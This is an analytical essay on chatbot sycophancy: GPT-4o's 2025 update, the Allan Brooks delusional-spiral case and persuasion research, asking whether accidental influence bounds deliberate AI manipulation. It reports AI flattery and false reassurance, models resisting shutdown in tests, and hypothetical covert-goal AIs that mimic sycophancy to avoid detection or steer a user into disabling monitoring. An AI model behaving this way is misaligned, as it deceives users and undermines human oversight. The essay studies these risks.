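# Accidental chatbot influence as a lower bound on deliberate AI manipulation

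## Sycophancy, manipulation and the GPT-4o episode

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is common in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and it drew public attention in 2025. That year, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering, and newspapers began to report on people who had developed false, sometimes ruinous beliefs over long conversations with chatbots. No one has shown that anyone intended to give them those beliefs.

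These events started a debate about what a chatbot could do to people if it were trying to manipulate them. According to the lower-bound argument, unintended influence has already changed what some users believe and do, so an AI that set out to manipulate people could do at least as much, and probably far more. On the resistance argument, deliberate manipulation triggers defences that agreement does not, so the inference from accidental to deliberate influence fails or weakens. Both positions depend on how sycophancy arises and how it differs from manipulation.

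### How training on ratings can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in two steps, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They train it on example answers written by people or existing systems. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, the developers' scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

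In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's choices. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to a large stock of such choices, so that it assigns every answer a number. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the reward, and σ turns any number into a probability. The larger the gap in reward, the more likely the higher-reward answer is predicted to win. Training then adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model.

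What this does to agreement is a question that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

which is its probability before this training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees half the time, and every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correcting answer. At β = 1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 73% of the time. At β = 2 it agrees 88% of the time.

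The training step amplifies a bias that the reward already has. If corrections earn the higher reward, training makes the model more truthful. If the starting model almost never goes along with a given falsehood, training has little to amplify. The bias has to come from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Its direction depends on the average strength of preference (in log-odds) across those comparisons, not on how many favor agreement, so a few pairs in which correction wins overwhelmingly can outweigh many in which agreement wins narrowly.

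Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour agreement because a supportive answer feels better, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's view, or because the rater holds the same misconception as the user. To find out how often this bias occurs in practice, they took factual questions, added pressure from a user who was wrong, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they then drew several answers from a model and kept only the top-scoring one, drawing more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

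Corrections still win on most prompts, and studies of the raters' own choices are similarly mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers checked which ones predicted the human choice. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour.

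In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since narrowed this account further. They count agreement as a fault only where the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They graded answers in three datasets of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement was also in cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, an open site where users vote on answers. It was slightly negative in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values across five countries.

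Ratings therefore look like only one source of sycophancy among several, and the popular account, that models learned to flatter because people like it, is too simple. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. They also trained a small model against automated graders, and inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the grading instructions stressed values such as empathy than when they played those values down. Still, a slight bias toward sycophancy in the ratings can have a large effect once training amplifies it, especially if other safeguards fail at the same time. By OpenAI's account, something like this happened in April 2025.

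### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised its users heavily. More seriously, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, by OpenAI's description. By Sunday the company had concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

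OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

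OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that governed release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured much the same thing the new training signal had rewarded, which was whether people liked the answers. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

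This is all OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company called it an early assessment and hedged its claim about the thumbs data with "likely". It did not report results from removing the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings were to blame is uncertain. The episode is good evidence that a developer can make a model markedly more sycophantic without intending to. It is weaker evidence about which signal caused the change, and it does not show how much the flattery changed anyone's mind.

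### Allan Brooks

Evidence of an effect on a person's beliefs has to come from individual cases. Journalists and researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce an increasingly false belief. One of the best documented cases is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, who gave his whole chat history to the New York Times. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the resulting investigation.

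On 6 May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, which had come up in a video his son wanted him to watch. He remarked that current mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks, and some 300 hours of conversation, the remark grew into a supposed new branch of mathematics that had broken the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks sent security agencies warnings that ChatGPT had drafted. He skipped meals and lost sleep. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

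Another chatbot helped Brooks stop believing in the discovery. On 24 May he described it to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical, and the response put the odds of its being true close to zero. The framing mattered, since a more leading question he had asked Gemini earlier had produced a reply that only fed his excitement (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). When the New York Times reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of his conversation with ChatGPT and asked for the next response, both continued much as ChatGPT had.

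Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. According to Milton, 86% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% flattered him as unique. ChatGPT also reported success when the code-breaking programs made little progress, told Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him, and pressed him to contact more people.

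The transcript is solid evidence of what Brooks and the chatbot said to each other, but much weaker evidence of why the conversation affected him so strongly. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, and his own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. His friends had also encouraged him. The April update cannot be the explanation, because the conversation began about a week after OpenAI withdrew it. Whatever ChatGPT contributed came from a version the company had not recalled. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that what happened was the predictable result of design choices, not an accident. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pledged to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

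### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

Whether ChatGPT manipulated Brooks depends on how manipulation is defined. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, gives a widely useful set of definitions. It uses persuasion as the broad term for influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The possibility of resistance separates persuasion from coercion.

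Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but people can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by playing on someone's emotions. In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation mix. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

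In this scheme, whether a chatbot's output is manipulative depends on how it is likely to affect the reader. The definition doesn't mention intention, so sycophancy can sometimes count. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy, flattery and mirroring (reflecting a person's own views, mood and wishes back to them, often in stronger form) among the features that build trust, which can serve honest argument as well as manipulation. But telling a frightened man that his worthless proof is sound also misrepresents information and damages his judgement, so it seems to qualify as manipulation.

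Many philosophers would object that manipulation requires intent. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gathers several such accounts. For Gregory Whitfield, manipulation is an intentional attempt to move someone away from what they would otherwise want or do, by methods that let the manipulator deny it. For Massimo Renzo, it involves intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. If these accounts are right, a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, even if it harms its users, although the people who build it still might.

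Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, instead argues in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons for it. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to keep people in the app, whatever the users' reasons, but not if they chose them because they help users see why a pause would do them good. The designers don't have to be plotting against the user. But the word "careless" can mislead, since manipulation still requires an aim, and a schemer who plans every move can also disregard whether the method shows people reasons. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk conceded that "carelessness" had made readers think of lazy people, and he now speaks of indifference.

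Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues that manipulation can occur without intention, and that the line should be drawn between accidental and non-accidental influence. A recommender system or a chatbot may have no intentions, but what it optimises for can explain why it influences people as it does, and that is enough to make the influence non-accidental.

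Klenk's view gives some grounds for calling GPT-4o's sycophancy manipulative. The thumbs-up signal rewarded answers because users approved of them, whether or not the answers gave users good reasons for anything, so it was no accident that the answers won approval. This reasoning doesn't extend to the particular beliefs that users ended up with. A reward for approval favours a false theory of numbers over a false theory of history only if the user will like it more.

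The lower-bound argument depends on this difference in targeting, which one can draw without settling how to define "manipulation". Untargeted influence is change in a user's beliefs or actions that neither the developer nor the model chose as an aim. Deliberate manipulation is influence that aims at a chosen belief or action and works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Someone who already regards sycophancy as manipulation can still ask what aiming at a chosen belief or action would add to it, and whether doing so would make people more guarded.

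## The argument that accidental influence sets a minimum for deliberate influence

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* observes that people often cite "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use, to show how easily an AI can influence someone. They draw different conclusions about deliberate manipulation. Some claim only that chatbots have shown a capacity to change people, which a more strategic AI could use. Others make the stronger claim that an AI with a goal could do at least as well as a sycophantic chatbot, because it could always choose to behave like one. The strongest claim is that deliberate effort usually works better than undirected effort, so an AI that set out to manipulate people would do better than one that merely flattered them, perhaps much better. All three are versions of the lower-bound argument,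 but they need different evidence.

### The capacity exists

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models that users relied on for work had been a mistake. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, but *kaiwilliams s shortform* points out that they had to turn on a setting for legacy models and then find GPT-4o in a submenu, which looked like deliberate discouragement.

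Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, drew a more alarming lesson in an online discussion, writing that GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, which AI models had previously done only in experiments. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) reported on tests in which Palisade Research saw OpenAI models prevent their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Demski wrote that GPT-4o could "totally rewrite" ordinary people's priorities, and that when OpenAI shut it down, its "brainwashed minions" got it back online.

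Another participant objected that this blurred two different stories. In one, a model acts strategically across many conversations to stay switched on. In the other, a developer overtunes a model into a sycophant, and people who like it protest when it goes away, although the model never had the goal of staying on. The objector thought that GPT-4o was simply a sycophant people liked, and warned that anyone who talked as if it had schemed would find it harder to be taken seriously if an AI ever did scheme.

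Demski granted that he had not been careful about the distinction, and he also supposed that the story was mostly about sycophancy. He replied that the important point was that "the capability has been demonstrated". He argued that a future AI plotting to avoid shutdown could use it, as could a capable AI that had no such plot but imitated the story of GPT-4o for purely statistical reasons. People who trained sycophantic models as weapons could use it too.

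Others in the discussion doubted that the two stories exclude each other. A sycophantic model supports whatever its user wants, so a user who wants the model back gets encouragement and practical help in campaigning for its return. One participant thought that GPT-4o might have tried to prevent its removal in some conversations but not others, for instance by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers. Also, if companies keep the models that users fight for, models that inspire such loyalty will survive more often, whether or not any of them tries to survive.

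The protests are poor evidence that GPT-4o changed anyone's priorities. Altman explained them partly by saying that people had built the model into their work, and we can't tell from the protests alone how many users missed a useful tool and how many had grown attached to something that flattered them. Delusional spirals are better evidence of a large change in a person, but what we can conclude from them depends on who the person was.

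Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are cautious on this point, although they argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a part of the book's online supplement written in August 2025, they collect press reports of such cases. In one, a mechanic started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation, and it eventually told him that he had brought it to life. In another, a woman had been managing her schizophrenia until ChatGPT convinced her that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. They note that many of the people in these reports had no history of mental illness, but call this only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AIs might manipulate healthy people as the technology improves.

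Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that some of these users would have had a psychotic episode anyway, since about 3% of people have one at some point and ChatGPT then had close to 200 million daily users. They answer that this hardly affects their main argument, which is about the chatbots' behaviour. A chatbot will readily agree in the abstract that one shouldn't flatter a person who is sliding into psychosis, but will then flatter such a person. They compare it to a man, John, who knows that telling fragile friends they are geniuses makes them worse, but does it anyway. They argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if all of his friends were already about to break down.

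For Yudkowsky and Soares, the cases mainly show that AIs steer in directions their developers did not intend, and that developers struggle to stop them even when publicly embarrassed. They explicitly deny inferring larger future harms from small present ones. They also see no strategy behind the cases, remarking that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager strongly under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

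The objection is harder to dismiss for the lower-bound argument. If sycophancy does this only to people who were already close to a breakdown, it sets a minimum for what a manipulator could do to them, but not to anyone else. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how an AI might gain political power, takes the cases as clear evidence that people are "hackable by existing AIs", but concedes that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average. It then supposes that smarter models will affect more of the rest of the population. That may well be right, but it is a forecast that the existing cases can't establish.

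An effect can also occur without anyone being able to produce it deliberately. A lottery regularly produces millionaires, but an honest operator can't choose who they will be. To use the capacity that Demski had in mind, an AI would need some idea of which people it could influence and what it could influence them to do or believe.

### A manipulator could always act like a sycophant

Part of the answer is that the AI might not need to know very much. Suppose it has a covert goal, an outcome that it is pursuing and that the user doesn't know about. It doesn't have to invent a new method of persuasion. It can predict what a sycophantic chatbot would reply and give that reply. For any one fixed outcome O, therefore,

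max_s P(O | s) ≥ P(O | s_syc)

Here s is any way the AI could conduct the conversation, s_syc is the way a sycophantic chatbot would conduct it, and P(O | s) is the probability of the outcome if the AI follows s. The left side is the highest probability that any available strategy can achieve. Sycophancy is one of those strategies, so the best one must do at least as well.

Suppose, as an invented example, that sycophancy alone leads 2 in 100 users to write to OpenAI asking it to bring back a model. An AI that wanted users to send such letters could get the same rate by being equally sycophantic, and it might get a higher rate by also raising the subject itself.

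The argument is mathematically indisputable, because the largest number in a list is never smaller than any other number in it. The doubts are all about whether it applies to real cases. The comparison must use the same outcome for accidental and deliberate influence, which is hard to do when flattery has led different users to such different beliefs. The manipulative AI must also have the access, time and trust that the sycophantic chatbot had, and it must not reveal its goal.

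These circumstances can go into the formula as a second condition, c. The known cases give some idea of how well flattery worked in the circumstances of 2025. A future manipulator will be working in new ones. Since the inequality compares strategies only within the same circumstances, the argument needs another step:

P(O | s_syc, c_new) ≥ P(O | s_syc, c_2025)

The argument requires flattery to work at least as well in the manipulator's situation as it did for ChatGPT. Whether it would depends partly on how many people the AI can reach. Suppose sycophancy causes a drastic change in 1 user in 10,000. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, that would be 50,000 people. At the same rate, an AI that needs to win over one particular engineer has a guaranteed minimum chance of 1 in 10,000, if the engineer is a typical user. The number of startling cases in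 the news is therefore a poor guide to the danger to any particular person.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* runs into this difficulty when it proposes that an AI might start with the head of an AI company. The essay gives separate reasons why such people would be easy targets: they got where they are partly by expecting AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased toward things they helped create. These are guesses about a few people, and the experience of ordinary ChatGPT users has little bearing on whether the guesses are right.

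Time and trust matter too. Brooks spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, and when he had doubts, he took them to ChatGPT. A popular assistant would have both advantages, but an AI writing to strangers from an unknown account would have neither, so the argument works best for a model that its developer released to the public without knowing it had a covert goal.

If the AI's replies match a sycophant's word for word, they cannot reveal its goal, but users could still learn of it from other sources. A researcher might compare many users' transcripts and notice that they all drift the same way, or the developer might announce that something was wrong. A person who has read about this may take the same compliment differently. An AI that departs from pure flattery to steer someone runs a larger risk of revealing its goal, and the resistance argument starts from that risk.

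Developers can also make flattery a worse option for a manipulator. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them, a passage quoted in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Training against sycophancy probably doesn't remove a model's ability to flatter. But if a company also watches for sycophancy after release, a manipulator that relies on it may get caught, and the minimum for deliberate influence falls. This was a weak limit in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that flattering behaviour persisted for months after OpenAI first tried to suppress it.

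The inequality also assumes the AI uses the best strategy available, which a real AI may not do. In the earlier example, flattery works on 2 users in 100. If the AI expects heavy pressure to work on 5 in 100 when it really works on 1 in 200, it will choose pressure and influence a quarter as many users as a sycophantic chatbot with no goal. This mistake is less likely when the AI can try several approaches on many users and keep whatever works, which it can't do if it has only one attempt on one person.

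### Aimed effort usually beats unaimed effort

Even if all these conditions hold, accidental influence sets only a minimum for deliberate influence. If flattery influences 2 users in 100, the best strategy might influence 90 in 100, or it might be flattery itself. Concluding that deliberate influence would be far greater also requires assuming that much better strategies exist and that an AI could find them.

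The main reason for believing both is that sycophancy was a by-product. Nobody searched for the replies that would best produce a particular belief, and training for users' approval is unlikely to have found them by chance. An AI that did search could choose when to act and drop whatever failed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a scenario in which such an AI backs many ambitious people and concentrates on those who make progress. A reader of that essay suggests that an AI able to simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation first, which would turn persuasion into an ordinary optimisation problem. Different salesmen, politicians and cult leaders also succeed with different people, so an AI that could imitate whichever of them suited the listener might persuade more people than any of them.

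This is a good reason to expect some improvement. It doesn't show how large the improvement would be, and people defeat some aims by pursuing them directly, such as when they try hard to seem spontaneous. Experiments on deliberate persuasion partly test the argument. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, on persuasion about policy issues and charitable donations. AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, even when the experts had chosen their issues, done research in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

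The AI's advantage came from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. AI is already very good at persuading people on purpose, but these contests did not measure what having that aim adds, because the humans and the AI were all trying to persuade. Supplying a lot of information can also be rational persuasion, and an AI that is good at it may not be good at manipulation.

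Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes much further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In a passage on propaganda, he takes "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that today's models can already have a powerful psychological influence. He then imagines much more powerful models that are part of people's daily lives and can study and influence them over months or years. He thinks such models could probably end up "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" into whatever beliefs their controllers chose. In this scenario, an unscrupulous human leader uses the AI to secure loyalty and suppress dissent. Amodei considers that people might find ways to immunise themselves against propaganda, but he thinks this would take AI of comparable power.

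The inequality isn't enough to support Amodei's forecast, which moves from some users to perhaps most people, and from beliefs that users helped to shape to any belief a ruler might choose. The forecast also involves a more capable AI that knows more about its target and has far longer to work. Much of the extra influence would come from those changes rather than from the influence being deliberate. A merely sycophantic AI with the same abilities and the same place in people's lives would presumably also be more influential than GPT-4o. Amodei seems to agree, because later in the essay he cites AI psychosis again as an early hint of what could go wrong through ordinary business incentives, when no AI is attacking anyone and no government is using it for control. There he asks whether AIs might found a religion with millions of converts, or leave most people in some sense addicted to them.

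The essay *levels of superpersuasion*, which ranks persuaders from the subhuman to those with total control over a person's behaviour, gives reasons to expect a lower ceiling. It argues that intelligence can't always make up for a narrow channel. A superhuman chess program that may use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can only send text or sound may be in a similar position. Hypnotists know that it helps to find suggestible people and calm them down, but the next step beyond this "could be arbitrarily harder". The essay compares this to selling a car, which is possible when the buyer wants one but close to impossible when they don't.

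Sycophancy seems to work mostly by persuading people of things they want to believe. Someone who hopes to have made a great discovery is easier to convince of it than someone who would rather not have. If most of the known cases are like this, one can't use them to estimate how hard it would be to move people toward things they don't want. Persuasion may also have less room for improvement than, say, mathematics. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the ability to persuade others has long affected how many children people have, so human minds may already be close to the limit. The commenter has doubts about this, given how persuasive language models have become.

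Even the doubters set a high upper limit, though. *levels of superpersuasion* considers it unlikely that an AI could do more than match the most charismatic leaders in history while tailoring its message to each of a great many people. That would still be far more influence than ChatGPT had on Brooks. And *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than humans. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took control of countries with human abilities, and an AI could help someone similar and wait for a crisis. This is a reason to take even a modest advantage seriously, but the evidence for it comes from the history of dictators and doesn't depend on any chatbot having flattered its users.

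## The argument that deliberate manipulation meets resistance

According to the resistance argument, flattery has changed some people, but this is weak evidence about an AI with a goal of its own. A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they already think or hope, which gives them little reason to be on guard. An AI with such a goal must eventually say things the user doesn't already believe, or ask for things the user didn't already want. Psychologists have studied this kind of persuasion for decades and found that people often scrutinize, resent and reject it.

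The lower bound still holds mathematically, since an AI can always choose to behave like a sycophant. But the bound can be close to zero for a specific goal, such as getting a bank clerk to hand over a password, because flattery alone almost never achieves that. To do better, the AI has to do something other than flatter, and according to the resistance argument, that is when people's defences start to work.

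### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce an effect, and a falsehood sometimes does that better. If listeners believed everything, listening could easily do them more harm than good. Yet people depend on one another's word all the time, which suggests that they are fairly good at deciding when to trust it.

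Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when someone looks aggressive or distracted.

Some of the checks concern the source, who has to be both competent and benevolent, meaning willing to share what they know honestly with this particular listener. Other checks concern the content. Understanding a sentence brings some related beliefs to mind, so a listener can notice with little extra effort that a new claim contradicts them. The listener's response then depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. They will ignore a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner, but if they had guessed that a man was in his early twenties,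 they will believe him when he says he is 29. When they are confident of both the source and the belief, they have to either trust the source less or revise the belief, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

Some experiments seemed to show that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants during a "false" signal, the participants tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing in the participants' lives depended on what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

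People are bad at telling from someone's manner that they are lying. Even trained observers find this hard, including when the liars are three years old. Vigilance therefore has to rely mainly on judging a speaker's knowledge and motives, and on comparing what they say with what one already believes.

### Mercier on mass persuasion

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, has extended the theory into a general argument that people are hard to influence. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or argues well, and that this makes them largely immune to mass persuasion. His 2020 book on the subject gives historical examples: medieval peasants ignored much of what their priests told them, the flyers and automated calls of US presidential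 campaigns have a net effect close to zero, and Nazi propaganda failed to make Germans like the Nazis.

False beliefs do spread, which Mercier explained mostly by demand in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He put fake news at 2 or 3% of the information on social networks and said that its readers are overwhelmingly people with extreme politics who already agreed with it. On his account, useless medical treatments exist in every culture because sick people want to do something. If he is right, persuaders succeed mainly by giving their audience what it wants, as sycophantic chatbots do.

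Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, though he said he knew little about language models. One of his main reasons was that attention is scarce. People already have more to read on any topic than they ever will, so another thousand articles would make no difference. This is a good reason to doubt the power of automated propaganda, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that people choose to open and talk to for hours.

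Mercier also attributes people's stubbornness to the unusual way they now get much of their information. They often can't tell where a claim came from or argue with whoever is making it, so they sensibly ignore most of what they disagree with. With friends, family and colleagues, he says, people mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot's user can ask questions and raise objections, so the exchange is more like talking to a colleague than watching an advertisement. Mercier's evidence therefore applies more to leaflets and broadcasts than to an assistant that someone has come to trust.

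### When people notice the attempt

In consumer research, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. For example, a shopper who hears that an offer ends tonight may recognise the deadline as a sales tactic. She then has a reason to distrust the salesman, and the deadline may make her less willing to buy.

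*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of this research, reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and think less of what the marketer was doing, but results varied considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on labels that mark content as paid for by a company. The labels lowered people's opinion of the brand and the source, and increased resistance.

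This resistance depends on people noticing the manipulation. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that whether consumers infer a motive to persuade depends on how readily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Personality can also matter. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains, and found that their opinions of a brand differed only when the manipulative intent was neither obvious nor well hidden. Prompting the gain-focused people to be suspicious made them react like the loss-focused people.

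People can also resist without thinking about the topic at all. According to the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to think or choose as they like, they push back to restore it. Being told that a message is designed to change their attitude could be enough to make them resist, whatever its topic.

The best measurements of these reactions come from studies of forewarning, in which experimenters tell participants that someone is about to try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of such studies. In the 17 studies where participants reported their views after receiving the message, those who had been warned agreed with it less than those who had not, by 0.38 standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, about 65% of unwarned participants agreed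 with the message more than the average warned participant did. Warnings reduced agreement in 94% of these studies. William Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found an effect of about the same size (a correlation of 0.18).

In five of the six experiments that directly compared high and low stakes, the warning produced more resistance when the topic had consequences for the participants, such as a university policy that would affect them soon. These experiments were small, with between 10 and 38 people in each group, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

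Warnings can also temporarily move people toward the message. In 20 studies that measured views between the warning and the message, participants had shifted toward the message by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was large when participants expected to hear from an expert and absent when they expected a peer. When the experimenters said the message had been cancelled, people mostly returned to their original views.

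A comparison with people who heard no message supports the resistance argument less. In seven studies, participants who received both a warning and the message ended up slightly closer to the message's position than people who heard nothing, by 0.21 standard deviations. Results varied enough across the studies that the true average could be zero, but they give no sign that warnings make persuasion backfire overall. A warning seems to reduce the message's effect without eliminating it.

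The warnings were also unusually clear, and an experimenter gave them no more than 15 minutes before the message. A real manipulator wouldn't give one. Whether warnings about AI work is a separate question.

### Why agreement passes the checks

People also examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones. Wood and Quinn report that when people in experiments are warned about a message that opposes their views on something important to them, they start producing arguments against it and in favour of what they already think. This fits the view of Sperber and colleagues that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, and so tends to find support for the reasoner's own side.

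These defences respond differently to agreement and steering. In an invented example, a network engineer believes that her manager undervalues her. A sycophantic chatbot tells her that she is right and that the manager is a fool. Another chatbot has the covert goal of getting her to switch off a monitoring system.

The engineer has her own beliefs to check what the chatbot says against. The claim about her manager fits them, so there is no contradiction to notice. The suggestion that the monitoring system is unnecessary conflicts with what she knows about her job, so she has to either change her mind about the system or think less of the chatbot.

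She also judges the source. Someone who agrees with her seems competent, because she thinks they got the answer right, and also seems to be on her side. The request about the monitoring system makes her wonder why a chatbot would care about it. If she suspects a motive, she can draw on what she has learned about salesmen and scams. She may also feel pushed and resist for that reason alone. The compliment doesn't raise this suspicion or require her to give anything up.

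Finally, she is likely to look for flaws in the argument for switching the system off, since she could lose her job for doing it. She has no comparable reason to look for flaws in the case against her manager. A small piece of evidence in Wood and Quinn supports this. In four studies, experimenters told people to expect a message arguing an extreme version of their own view, and the warning had no significant effect on their views. The estimate is rough because there were so few studies, and none of them tested what happened after people received the message.

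Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that chatbots may get past these checks even without flattery. He describes vigilance as a search for reasons to doubt, so people provisionally accept a message that gives them none. In humans, fluent speech about a difficult subject usually indicates knowledge, and patient help usually indicates goodwill, but a language model can produce both kinds of behavior with almost no effort. It also earns no commission, so people may never classify the conversation as persuasion. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and limits it to systems designed to be helpful. But a chatbot with a covert goal would look just as disinterested until it asked for something strange, and it might agree with users at first before trying to steer them.

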